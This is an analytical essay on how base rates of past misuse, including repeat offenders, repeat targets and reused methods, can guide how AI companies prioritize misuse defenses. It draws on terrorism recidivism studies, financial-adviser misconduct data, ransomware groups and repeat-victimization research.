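# Using base rates of prior attempts to prioritize AI misuse defenses

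## What past attempts can tell a defender of AI systems

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people, for example to write malware, run a fraud, track dissidents or work toward a weapon. Security researchers call the people and groups who attempt it "threat actors". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, broke up between December 2025 and August 2026. The threat actors included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. One case involved a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users.

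A company that offers an AI model to the public has several defenses against misuse, and they compete for the same money, computing power and staff. The earliest is refusal training, in which human or AI raters score the model's answers during development and the company uses the scores to teach it to turn down harmful requests. This does not stop all misuse, so developers add classifiers, separate programs that read the requests or the replies and flag the dangerous ones. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models, such monitors are now standard for the most capable models, but those that read text can add significant delay and computation.

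Account monitoring follows the user over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation, and trained reviewers then read it in context, because a message that looks harmless alone may belong to a worrying pattern. If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI bans the user and may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Testing before release examines the model itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff check whether a new model is capable enough to meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. The company does not deploy a model above its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced that risk.

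None of these defenses is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes all current techniques as flawed but layers of them as much stronger protection. Defenders therefore need several and have to decide how much to spend on each.

Prior attempts can help defenders decide which defenses to prioritize, because they are evidence about what will come next. A prior attempt is an earlier attack or misuse that left a record, whether or not it worked. A list of banned users is worth keeping only if banned users come back, and a classifier trained on last year's scam messages is useful only if this year's scammers write similar ones. Other defenses have no such record to draw on. For example, a test for help with a kind of weapon that no user has yet tried to build relies on threat modeling, which means working out who might attack, how, and with what harm. Defenders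 therefore have to decide how much weight to give recorded attempts relative to attacks that have only been hypothesized.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016), a manual for police analysts, bases prevention on incidents that repeat. It sets school shootings aside because they are too rare in any one place for an analyst to find their causes that way, and recommends routine security and a well-prepared response plan for them. Relying on imagination instead of past incidents can also mislead defenders. *Focus on high priority threats*, a post about threat modeling on the Shostack + Friends Blog, warns that people often prioritize the threats that come to mind first and stop searching once the budget for fixes seems full. Its example is academic research on language model security, much of which dealt with model theft. Theft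 is a pressing matter for the companies that own the models, but perhaps a smaller one than help with planning a mass shooting.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined group over a defined period, before accounting for the details of a particular case. The group of past cases used to calculate the rate is called the reference class. Changing the group or the period can change the rate a great deal.

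The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, provides an extreme example. Its analysts calculated the yearly chance of dying in an attack by a foreign-born terrorist on US soil. They got about 1 in 4.5 million for 1975 through 2023, but about 1 in 157 million when they counted from January 2002. The second figure is some 35 times smaller, almost entirely because it leaves out the attacks of September 11, 2001, which caused about 98% of the 3,046 deaths in the longer period and were 213 times as deadly as the next-worst attack.

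Neither figure is a mistake. Somebody who wants to know what an ordinary year looks like should probably use the later period. Somebody deciding whether to pay for protection against catastrophes can hardly throw out the catastrophe. The choice of class contains a judgment about which past years resemble the coming one, and no amount of counting makes that judgment for the analyst. (Cato used its figures against writers who saw a raised threat in recent FBI warnings. It also called the base rate a starting point, to adjust as new evidence comes in, which seems right whatever one thinks of the dispute.)

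A class can also be too broad. The policing manual describes a project in Charlotte, North Carolina, that began with thefts from cars downtown. Most of the thefts happened in parking facilities, and after counting the parking spaces, the analysts found that cars in surface lots ran six times the risk of cars in garages. An average for "downtown cars" would have described neither group well. Separating the two led to a cheaper remedy, improving lighting, fencing and supervision only in the lots. The count of spaces was crucial because the number of thefts has to be divided by something to give a rate.

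A defender of an AI system also has to choose which class of past cases to take a base rate from. One account can belong to the classes of all accounts, accounts opened this week, accounts that ask about pathogens, and accounts whose owner the company has banned before. Each class has a different rate of misuse. A reasonable working rule is to include a feature in the definition of the class only if the rate changes with it. But every added feature shrinks the class, and a rate from twelve past cases is mostly noise. A class with no past cases needs different methods, which belong in the discussion of attacks that have not yet happened.

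### Who, whom and how

The offender, the target and the method can each repeat from one attack to the next. Recidivism means that a known offender, whether a person or a group, offends again. Target persistence means that a target is more likely to be attacked after a first attack. Method reuse means that the same attackers or others repeat a technique.

Criminologists have long distinguished offenders from targets in this way. The policing manual borrows a scheme from John Eck and William Spelman, who sort problems into wolves, ducks and dens. An armed robber who hits one bank after another is a wolf. Taxi drivers robbed by different people in different places are ducks. A bar with constant fights, always among different customers, is a den. According to the manual, pure cases are rare, and the practical question is which element dominates. The scheme has no category for methods, but the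 Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem Analysis Triangle* adds that incidents also cluster by behavior, which is close to clustering by method.

Two invented cases show the difference between kinds of repetition that are easy to confuse. In the first, a woman with no history of wrongdoing reads on a forum how a fraud ring used a chatbot to write love letters from a fictitious man. She copies the scheme and tries it on a retiree whom nobody has tried to cheat before. This is method reuse without recidivism or target persistence. A list of banned users wouldn't stop her, but a classifier trained on the ring's letters might. In the second, a hacker whom the company has already banned opens a new account and attacks the same hospital as last time, using a technique nobody has seen. The classifier would be of little use against him, but recognizing his account would help, and so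 would warning the hospital.

Evidence that offenders return therefore doesn't, by itself, show that methods are reused. But repeat offenders, repeat targets and repeat methods often occur together. Tilley (2013), in *Analyzing and Responding to Repeat Offending*, a guide for police, notes that when burglars break into the same house again, they are often prolific repeat offenders. He expects offenders to return to the same or similar targets because they already know the risks, the rewards and a method that worked. *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* adds that offenders learn from one another as groups break up and new ones form, which means a technique can stay in use after its inventor stops offending.

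### From a base rate to one account

Suppose an analyst knows the base rate of misuse and then learns something about a particular person, say that the company has banned this person before. Bayes' rule tells the analyst how far to move. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. (A chance of 5% means odds of 1 to 19.) The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

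The likelihood ratio here is the share of misusers who have an earlier ban, divided by the share of everyone else who has one. A ratio of 1 means that an earlier ban does not help distinguish misusers from other users.

In a hypothetical example, a service has banned 2,000 people. Over the following year, 5% of them (100 people) return and misuse the service. Of its ten million other users, 0.01% (1,000 people) misuse it. For simplicity, each misuser causes one incident.

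| Group | Misuse | No misuse | Total | Rate of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned before | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Both together | 1,100 | 10,000,900 | 10,002,000 | about 0.011% |

Before the analyst knows about the ban, the odds that a given person is a misuser are 1,100 to 10,000,900, or about 1 to 9,092. Among misusers, 100 of 1,100 have an earlier ban, or 9.1%. Among everyone else, 1,900 of 10,000,900 do, or 0.019%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 479. Multiplying the starting odds by 479 gives odds of 1 to 19, a 5% chance, which matches the top row of the table.

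With the full table in hand the rule was unnecessary. It becomes useful when the pieces come from different places, for instance when a company has measured the likelihood ratio on one product and wants to apply it to a new one. Say the new product attracts a tenth as much misuse, so that the starting odds are about 1 to 91,000. The same evidence, with the same ratio of 479, now gives odds of about 1 to 190, or roughly half a percent. The earlier ban means as much as it did before. The reference class changed, and the conclusion fell tenfold with it. (This assumes that the ratio carries over from one product to the other, which somebody ought to check.)

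Analysts also go wrong when they multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence as though the evidence were unrelated. Suppose the person with the earlier ban also uses a familiar scam script. If most people who use that script have earlier bans, the script adds little to what the ban already showed, and multiplying by a full second ratio counts one fact twice. Recidivism, target persistence and method reuse often coincide, so anyone who scores accounts on all three risks this error.

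The 5% depends on the choice of reference class. It is the rate among all 2,000 banned people, including those who never came back. If only 400 of them opened another account, the rate among returners is 100 in 400, or 25%. A reviewer looking at a returner's account needs the second rate, provided the company can tell who the returners are, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Relative risk and share of incidents

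Relative risk is the rate of offending in one group divided by the rate in another. In the invented example, 5% of people with an earlier ban misuse the service, compared with 0.01% of everyone else. The relative risk is therefore 500, and very few signals in security are that strong.

The share of incidents is the fraction of all incidents that come from one group. Returning users cause 100 of 1,100, or about 9%.

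Both numbers describe the same year on the same service. If the company kept out every banned user, it would prevent 100 incidents and still face 1,000. An improvement to refusal training that stopped only one in five incidents, regardless of who was behind them, would prevent 220. Even a strong signal about a person, such as a past ban, can cover very little of the problem when few people have it.

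The signal is still useful. A reviewer who checks the 2,000 banned users will find one misuser for every 20 people, whereas a reviewer who checks everybody else will find one for about every 10,000. A manager can therefore use the relative risk of 500 to decide where to spend reviewers' time first. But the share of incidents that banned users account for limits how much those reviews can achieve, and it is a mistake to treat the 500 as a measure of that limit.

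The two are connected by a short formula. If p is the fraction of the population in the risky group and R is the relative risk, then

share of incidents = pR / (pR + 1 − p)

A small group accounts for half of all incidents when its fraction of the population, p, is about 1/R. With a relative risk of 500, that is one person in 500. If the service had banned 20,000 people instead of 2,000, and the same 5% had come back to misuse it, they would have caused 1,000 incidents, as many as everyone else. So the case for concentrating on known offenders depends on how many of them there are as well as how often they reoffend.

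This arithmetic has long been familiar in medicine. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than the few at high risk. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea on a population sample with 29 years of follow-up. Most cases of dementia arose among people at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed it. The researchers concluded that programs aimed only at the high-risk group are unlikely to reduce the total number of cases much. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* presents Rose's point alongside an argument for focusing on the high-risk group. Where an outcome is frequent, doctors need to treat fewer people for each success, as in the reviewer's comparison of 20 against 10,000.

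A small share of offenders commits much of the crime, but they are much harder to identify in advance than in hindsight. In Marvin Wolfgang's study of a Philadelphia cohort, according to the policing manual, around 5% of offenders accounted for 40% of crimes, but that figure was calculated from completed records. Tilley cites a long study of boys in which a third of those who became persistent offenders had shown none of the risk factors at ages 8 and 9, and half of those with the most risk factors did not become persistent offenders. A defender of AI systems has only the information available beforehand, so the Philadelphia figure overstates how well they could target the few people likely to do the most harm.

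These calculations weight every incident equally. If one of the 1,000 newcomers does more damage than the other 1,099 misusers combined, as the 2001 hijackers did among foreign-born terrorists, neither the 500 nor the 9% would reflect that damage.

### Four different counts

The invented service came with a complete list of incidents. Real defenders never have one. They have numbers of four kinds, which people tend to treat as interchangeable:

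- attempts, the occasions on which somebody tried to use the system for harm
- successes, the attempts that led to the harm (some analysts count a success earlier, when the model gives the help)
- detections, the cases that the company or the police noticed, including some false alarms
- reports, the cases that somebody made public

Attempts can far outnumber successes. Cato counts 112 foreign-born terrorists whom US courts convicted of attacking or planning attacks on American soil in the years after 2001. Nine of them had murdered someone, and another 12 had injured people. A base rate that counted all the plotters would be about twelve times as high as one that counted only the killers. An AI company may well care more about the plotters, since they are the ones who would look for help.

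Incomplete detection also distorts the picture, especially estimates of recidivism. US police cleared 45% of reported violent crimes in 2009 but only 12% of burglaries. Tilley supposes that each offense has a 20% chance of detection, which makes the chance that the police catch two in a row 4%, and three under 1%. On the same assumption, 64% of people who commit exactly two offenses never enter the records, 32% enter them once and 4% enter them twice. Eight in nine of those known to the police would therefore look like one-time offenders, even though they had committed two offenses.

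Closer attention to known offenders, however, makes them look like a larger part of the problem than they are. Police watch people they have arrested before, and SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that OpenAI considers repeat behavior when it enforces its rules. On balance, Tilley still expects arrest data to understate repeat offending, partly because most offenders seem to get better at avoiding capture. It is unclear whether this holds for AI accounts, since a company can watch a suspicious account far more closely than police can watch a burglar.

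Counts of banned accounts show how little a total of detections may reveal about attempts. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026, July update). This sixteenfold rise in a year does not establish that misuse rose as much. The 2025 page named only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban, while the later pages also name the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Somebody who uses Claude for homework from an unsupported country could therefore appear in the same total as somebody who uses it to write ransomware. One person can also hold many accounts, and better detection raises the count even if behavior stays the same. Some bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned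 1,700 bans. Estimating a base rate of misuse from these totals would require the reason for each ban, a way to convert accounts into people, and the total number of users.

Published cases are a still smaller and less representative selection. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 collection "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. This is a sensible way to choose cases, because other defenders learn more from new methods than from repeats of old ones, but estimates of method reuse based on published cases would be too low. Comparing companies by their published cases is also unreliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring, so a company with many published cases may simply be more open.

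Defenses also change the counts. The Shostack post points out that a list of priorities is hard to evaluate afterwards, because the defenses people build may prevent the problems they ranked highest. If a company builds a classifier against an attack it fears and then records no such attack, the classifier may have stopped the attack or may not have been needed, and the record fits both explanations about equally well.

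## Offenders who try again: terrorists, fraudsters and hackers

Terrorists who return to terrorism are easier to count than most repeat attackers because courts record the people they convict. Most researchers who have tracked convicted terrorists report that between zero and 17% returned, though the figure is above 60% in two studies. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whom the researchers included and what they counted as a return.

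### Released terrorists

Hodwitz (2021), in *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)*, tracked people whom US courts had convicted of terrorism-related offenses since September 11, 2001. By June 2020, 354 of them had left prison and 11 had reoffended, or 3.1%. Reoffending here meant any crime or parole violation that brought in the justice system. The 11 cases include domestic violence, forgery, illegal use of food stamps and driving without a license. Only one had even a possible link to terrorism: a smuggler whose earlier clients had included members of Hezbollah went back to smuggling, for profit. The rate of return to terrorism in this group was therefore zero, or 0.3% if the smuggler counts. (Zero in a sample of 354 doesn't prove a true rate of zero. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by 354, a little under 1%.)

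*Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) uses the country's central criminal record, which lists 657 people with terrorism convictions between 2006 and 2024. The study excludes cases with unreliable dates and 208 people tried in their absence, because it was unclear whether they were still alive or in the country. Of the remaining 407, 18.7% had a new conviction of some kind, and for more than half of those the first new offense was a traffic violation. Ten people (2.5%) had a new conviction for terrorism. An earlier Belgian study, summarized in *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (Silke and Morrison, 2020), covered 557 jihadist convicts and found 13 repeat terrorists (2.3%). Adding suspected cases raised the figure to 4.8%.

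Reoffending rates in the US are higher when the reference class includes domestic extremists. Jensen, Doody and Akers (2024), in *Risk and Rehabilitation*, followed 1,803 people who had served prison terms or probation for extremist crimes, and 18.1% reoffended. About 13% of the whole group, or nearly three quarters of the reoffenders, committed a new extremist crime. Hodwitz's database holds only people with terrorism convictions, most of them tied to foreign organizations. It leaves out most domestic extremists because US prosecutors usually charge them with ordinary crimes such as weapons violations. In the larger sample, 7.7% of jihadists committed a new crime of any kind, against 19.8% of domestic extremists and 44.2% of those whose cause was opposition to abortion. Jensen, Doody and Akers also defined reoffending more loosely than Hodwitz did, counting breaches that only led a court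 to tighten someone's supervision.

| Source | Group | Follow-up | Any new offense | New terrorist or extremist offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodwitz | 354 released in the US | up to 19 years | 3.1% | 0 to 0.3% |
| Vande Velde and Mine | 407 convicted in Belgium | up to 18 years | 18.7% | 2.5% |
| Jensen and colleagues | 1,803 released or on probation in the US | varies, some under a year | 18.1% | about 13% |
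| Silke and Morrison | 196 released in England and Wales | up to 7 years | not given | 3% |
| Silke and Morrison | 453 released in Northern Ireland | 13 years | 5% | 2.2% |
| Silke and Morrison | 714 released from Guantanamo Bay | up to 15 years | not given | 16.9% |

The Guantanamo figure comes from US intelligence and counts confirmed returns to violent extremism, with or without a conviction. An independent review with stricter criteria put the combined rate of confirmed and suspected cases at no more than 8.4%.

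Rates based on convictions are probably too low. Usman Khan killed two people near London Bridge in November 2019, about a year after his release from a sentence for planning terrorist attacks. The British count omits him because police shot him dead before a court could convict him again. Including him raises the rate from 3% to 3.6%. Slow courts also lower the measured rate. None of the 80 Belgians in the sample convicted in 2022 or later had a recorded new offense of any kind, which Vande Velde and Mine attribute to delays in trials and record-keeping. An earlier round of the same research, which stopped in 2020 and included people tried in their absence, found a terrorist recidivism rate of only 1.1%.

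Prison and supervision also make these rates harder to interpret. The median Belgian sentence for terrorism is around five years, which means many of the 407 spent much of the study period in prison, and the criminal record doesn't show when they got out. In the United States, 78% of the people in Hodwitz's database received supervised release, for 7.7 years on average. Hodwitz doubts that many of them are hiding new terrorist activity, because supervisors caught people for offenses as small as using a computer. That seems a fair argument about detection, but such close supervision presumably also prevents some offending. If so, the 3.1% figure is a poor guide to what the same people would do without supervision.

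### Why the memoirs give a higher figure

To avoid the gaps in official records, Altier, Boyle and Horgan (2020), in *Returning to the Fight*, read 87 autobiographies by members of more than 70 terrorist groups and identified 185 separate periods of involvement. Altier and Boyle (2019), in *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release*, report that 82 of these periods ended in prison, and that the person returned to terrorism after 64% of those 82. When people had left by choice, 58% returned.

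A memoir covers decades and can include crimes the police never discovered, and both legitimately raise the count. Most of the writers also lacked the parole officers and rehabilitation programs that released terrorists have now. Altier and Boyle think strict security, long sentences and short follow-up periods probably explain the low official rates.

Sampling and counting methods also contribute to the gap, independently of how terrorists behave. A sample drawn from autobiographies would probably miss someone who joined a group at 19, left at 20 and became an electrician. The rate also depends on whether researchers count people or departures. Suppose nine people each leave terrorism once and never return, while a tenth leaves five times and returns four times. One person in ten has returned, but 4 of the 14 departures, or 29%, ended in a return. Sageman (2021), in *On Recidivism*, objects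 that the sample is unrepresentative and argues that Altier, Boyle and Horgan confused a base rate with the percentage of recidivists in a sample.

The objection looks right about the 64%, but the memoirs are better evidence on who returns and when. The writers were most likely to go back in their middle to late twenties, and the chance fell below 20% by age 45. It was higher for people who kept their radical beliefs or their contacts in the movement.

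The other outlier, an Israeli study with a five-year rate of 60.2%, mostly reflects a different population. According to Silke and Morrison, its "security prisoners" had served 32 weeks on average. Some had spent less than a week in custody, and some had no conviction. Many may have been rioters or street protesters.

### What a low rate implies

Hodwitz compares released terrorists with ordinary released prisoners, 30% to 60% of whom typically reoffend within three to five years. That comparison would be useful to a parole board, although it compares one narrow type of offense with all crime. Police deciding whom to watch need to know how much more likely a convicted terrorist is to commit terrorism than other people are.

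In Belgium, people already convicted of terrorism were roughly 1,000 times as likely as the average resident aged 16 or over to be convicted of it in a given year. Belgium convicted 657 people over 19 calendar years, or about 35 a year. It has about nine million residents aged 16 or over (a rounded estimate), so that is one conviction a year for every 260,000 residents. Most of the 407 people in the follow-up were convicted after 2014, so we assume an average follow-up of six years. Ten new terrorism convictions among 407 people in six years is about 0.4% a year, or one in 244.

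That figure is a rough estimate. If everyone in the sample had been at risk of reoffending for the full 19 years, which is certainly too long, the ratio would still be about 340. A fairer comparison group also lowers the ratio, because terrorism convicts are mostly young men. If men under 40 make up a fifth of the adult population and seven in ten of the convicts, the six-year estimate drops from 1,000 to about 300. Police also watch convicted terrorists more closely than other young men, which inflates the ratio by an unknown amount. Still, only enormous errors would bring it anywhere near 1. A 2.5% recidivism rate, though low for a parole decision, is therefore extremely high for deciding whom to monitor.

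*Doing it again* (Hacker and Pisoiu, 2024) covers 105 jihadist attacks by 133 attackers in Europe between 2014 and 2022. Twelve of the attackers, or 9%, had an earlier terrorism conviction, and they took part in 11 of the attacks. Perfect surveillance of every convicted terrorist in Europe could therefore have prevented at most about one in ten of these attacks.

Those 11 attacks killed an average of 13.8 people each, compared with 2.3 for attackers with no criminal record. They account for about 150 of the 405 deaths, a much larger share than one in ten. Hacker and Pisoiu conclude that repeat terrorists operate more professionally. But the evidence that they are more lethal is thin, because the Paris attacks of November 2015 alone killed 130 people. The other ten attacks killed about two people each on average, no more than those of first-time offenders. Hacker and Pisoiu reply that the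 other groups also include extreme cases, such as the truck attack in Nice, so the averages of all three groups depend on a handful of events. A firmer difference is that 36% of attacks involving a repeat terrorist had several attackers, compared with 7% of the rest.

Eleven of the 12 were already known to the authorities as potential threats, and five were reportedly under surveillance at the time. Identifying them as threats was not enough to prevent the attacks. However, the collection leaves out plots that the police stopped, so it doesn't show that surveillance generally fails.

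The evidence on how long to monitor terrorism offenders after release is mixed. In the earlier Belgian study, most of those who returned to terrorism did so within nine months of release. *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers*, an analysis of 12 alleged plots and attacks, gives a median gap of two and a half years and finds no typical interval.

### Financial advisers with a record

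The data on fraud are better, at least for US financial advisers. Advisers must register under their own names, and a public database lists their customer disputes, regulatory penalties and criminal convictions. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses this database to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counts an entry as misconduct only if the entry suggests wrongdoing, such as a dispute that ended with a payment to the customer. Only about 7% of the allegations it analyzes involve outright fraud, and unsuitable investments are a more common complaint.

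In an average year, 0.6% of advisers had a new case of misconduct. Those with an earlier case were about five times as likely as the average adviser to have one. Bad employers or gullible local customers could have explained part of that difference, so Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Advisers with an earlier record still had a yearly risk 2.4 percentage points higher than those without one.

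They also checked whether bad luck could explain the pattern. Advisers with a first offense stayed in the data for another 3.6 years on average. If misconduct struck at random at 0.6% a year, the chance of a second case in that time would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 2%

The actual share of repeat offenders among advisers with a record was 27%. About 1% of American physicians face a malpractice case in a given year, a rate similar to that of advisers, but more than half face one eventually. Adviser misconduct is less widely spread and is concentrated in about 8% of advisers.

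The risk also falls over time. One year after a case of misconduct, an adviser had an 11% chance of another. By the fifth year the chance was about 4%, and by the ninth 1.5%, still more than double the average. Some of the early peak may come from advisers who sold a single bad product to many clients. If those clients complained at different times, one decision would appear in the data as several offenses.

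On these figures, past offenders account for a larger share of adviser misconduct than of terrorist attacks. About 7% of advisers have a record, and if they offend at five times the average rate, they account for roughly a third of new misconduct. The exact share depends on how many already had their record at the start of each year. Convicted terrorists have a relative risk in the hundreds but took part in only a tenth of the European attacks, because there are so few of them.

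Employers only partly use this information. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those find work in the industry within a year, often at firms that employ more people with misconduct records. Customers could look up the records too, though many probably don't know they exist. A company that bans someone from an AI model has no compulsory register of names to check, so it would find equivalent figures harder to establish.

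### Hackers and ransomware groups

Reoffending rates are harder to estimate for hackers. Many work from countries that won't extradite them, and courts often convict those they can try of fraud or theft, which makes them hard to separate from other offenders in the records. Individual cases vary. Albert Gonzalez became a paid informant for the US Secret Service after his arrest in 2003 and, while working for it, helped steal tens of millions of payment card numbers. Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager, broke into the games company Rockstar in 2022 while on bail for earlier hacks. Police had taken his laptop, so he used a phone and a streaming stick plugged into a hotel television. Kevin Mitnick returned to hacking after his first prison term but became a security consultant after his second. These cases show that supervision can fail even when the authorities know who the offender is, but they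 can't be used to estimate a rate because hackers who quietly stop get little coverage.

Organizations need to be treated separately from their members, because either can continue without the other. In terrorism, what happens to the organization seems to affect what its members do. Sri Lanka captured about 12,000 members of the Tamil Tigers when it destroyed the group in 2009, and had released most of them by the end of 2011. Silke and Morrison infer a reoffending rate of possibly under 1%. Northern Ireland's rate was also low after the 1998 peace agreement. Similarly, the rates in the memoirs were high except in the one case where a whole group chose to disarm.

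Ransomware groups, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them, rarely stop for good after a shutdown or police seizure. DarkSide shut down in May 2021 after its attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. BlackMatter appeared that summer and closed in the autumn, and another group, ALPHV, followed. The FBI linked many of ALPHV's developers and money launderers to DarkSide and BlackMatter. It seized ALPHV's website in December 2023, but the group kept operating and two months later crippled Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. In February 2024 police from several countries took over the servers of LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups, but LockBit had a new site running within a week.

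An analyst who tracks groups only by name would count DarkSide, BlackMatter and ALPHV as three first-time offenders and miss the recidivism. Matching groups by code alone can lead to the opposite mistake. After the FBI shut down the Hive group in January 2023, a new group, Hunters International, began using much of Hive's code and said it had bought the code. If that is true, an analyst who relied on the code would mistake new people using an old method for returning offenders. Connecting one name to the next takes evidence about people and money as well as software.

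These are also the famous cases. Groups that disband after a raid and never come back attract little attention, so we can't tell from these examples how often police action works. A group that returns within a week also may not have fully recovered. If it has lost its servers and its partners' trust, it may attack less often or earn less, which a simple count of groups that reappear would miss.

### Aum Shinrikyo

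A known attacker can also return with a different weapon. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near. In November 1989 its members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was preparing a case against the group, along with his wife and baby son. The following year they began trying to kill on a much larger scale, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, from vehicles in the Tokyo area. In the summer of 1993 they pumped a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo's Kameido district.

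Nobody is known to have died in these biological attacks. The anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines, which doesn't cause the disease in people. The group's chemical attacks were deadlier. In June 1994 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute involving the group. Eight people died, one of them years later. On March 20, 1995, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

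An analyst in early 1994 who knew about every earlier attempt would have seen the danger more clearly by sorting the record by actor than by method. The group's biological weapons had failed every time and it had yet to kill anyone with sarin, so a record sorted by method would have been reassuring. But its members had already committed murder, kept attempting mass killing, and had the money and the chemists to try something else. A base rate that counted only successes would have left out the most useful evidence, that failure had not made them stop.

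No such analyst existed, because the authorities did not recognize the biological attacks when they happened. Neighbors in Kameido complained of a foul smell and officials took a sample of the liquid, but scientists identified the bacteria only years later. The police knew that the Sakamoto family had disappeared, that one of the group's badges had been found in their home, and that people living near the group's buildings had complained. Those signals look obvious now partly because everyone knows what followed. Many groups attract complaints and never attack anyone, and a fair test of early warning would have to count them too.

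The case for watching the group became much stronger after Matsumoto. Investigators at first focused on a local man who had reported the poisoning and kept chemicals at home. But late in 1994, the police found traces of sarin production in soil near Aum's main compound. They were preparing to raid the group when its members attacked the subway.

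## Targets that are attacked again

Defenders who can't identify the attackers may still know whom they attacked, which is useful because much crime affects people and places that have been targeted before. Farrell and Pease (2017), in *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations*, cite a study in which 2% of the population suffered 44% of all property crime.

Criminologists explain this target persistence in two ways. Under risk heterogeneity, some targets are always more exposed than others. A house with a weak back door, for instance, tempts any burglar who walks past. Under event dependence, the attack itself raises the chance of another, for example because the burglar now knows the layout and expects the owners to replace the television. Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, call the first explanation "flag", because an attack signals a risk that already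 existed, and the second "boost".

### The same counts from different causes

In two hypothetical scenarios, 1,000 companies each face at most one attack a year for two years. In the first, 480 companies run an outdated login system, and each has a 50% chance of being attacked every year, regardless of what happened the year before. The other 520 are never attacked. In the second, all 1,000 companies are alike. Each has a 20% yearly chance of being attacked until its first attack, which raises the chance to 60%.

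| Attacks over two years | Companies, risk heterogeneity | Companies, event dependence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 640 |
| One | 240 | 240 |
| Two | 120 | 120 |

In the first version, a quarter of the 480 weak companies suffer two attacks, half suffer one, and a quarter escape by luck and join the other 520 in having none. In the second version, attackers hit 200 companies in the first year and 120 of those again in the second year. The remaining 80 are attacked only once, as are 160 companies first hit in the second year.

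An analyst with only these totals couldn't tell risk heterogeneity from event dependence, yet they call for different defenses. If a weak login system explains the repeat attacks, the money is best spent finding and replacing it everywhere, including at the 240 weak companies that weren't attacked in the first year. If the companies all started out alike, an inspection beforehand would find nothing to fix, and the money should go to quick help after an attack, such as changing passwords and watching for the attacker's return. Under event dependence, blocking ten first attacks in the first year also prevents four more in the second, because those ten companies stay at a 20% risk instead of rising to 60%. Under risk heterogeneity, blocking ten attacks doesn't reduce attacks the following year, because the login system is as weak as before.

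The dates of repeat attacks help to separate the explanations. A permanent weakness is as dangerous a year after an attack as a day after, whereas a boost usually fades. Johnson (2008), in *Repeat Burglary Victimisation*, simulated burglaries with different mixtures of the two. Differences between homes were enough to concentrate burglaries in space, but Johnson could reproduce the timing of repeats only by adding a boost. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, show that an analyst who leaves out a lasting risk factor can overestimate the boost. Real records are therefore harder to interpret than simulations, because no analyst knows every risk factor behind them.

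Protecting recent victims works under either explanation. In the example, perfect protection for every company hit in the first year would prevent 120 attacks in both versions. The best-known real case is Kirkholt, a public housing estate near Manchester, where a project strengthened the doors and windows of burgled homes and asked close neighbors to keep watch. Farrell and Pease report that repeat burglaries disappeared and the overall rate fell dramatically. Later projects had mixed results, with burglary falling in 17 of 24. Kirkholt's tactics were difficult to copy elsewhere, and just telling victims about their higher risk was not enough.

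### Terrorists who return to the same area

Terrorist attacks also cluster. *Near-repeat terrorism* (2024) examines more than 50,000 attacks for near repeats, which are pairs of attacks close together in both time and place (within a week and ten miles, for example). Near repeats were more common than chance would explain for 28 of the 30 organizations studied. The weapons and types of target in these attacks differed widely between organizations. A defender could therefore expect most groups to strike again soon and nearby, but would need each group's own record to guess the weapon and type of target.

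Chuang, Ben-Asher and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Local alliances and rivalries shape near-repeat terror activity*, measured how long the raised risk lasts for al-Qaeda, ISIS and local insurgents. Such a measurement needs care because even random attacks bunch together. A week contains six pairs of days that are one day apart but only one pair that is six days apart. If attacks fall at random within a window of w days, the chance that two of them are t days apart is

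P(t) = 2(w − t) / (w(w − 1))

Chuang and colleagues checked 44-week windows for more short gaps between attacks than this formula predicts. The risk of another attack by the same group within 20 kilometers stayed high for about four weeks after an al-Qaeda attack and about ten weeks after an ISIS attack. Gaps between attacks more than 100 kilometers apart looked random. Urban crime has a similar pattern over a few hundred meters and two to six weeks.

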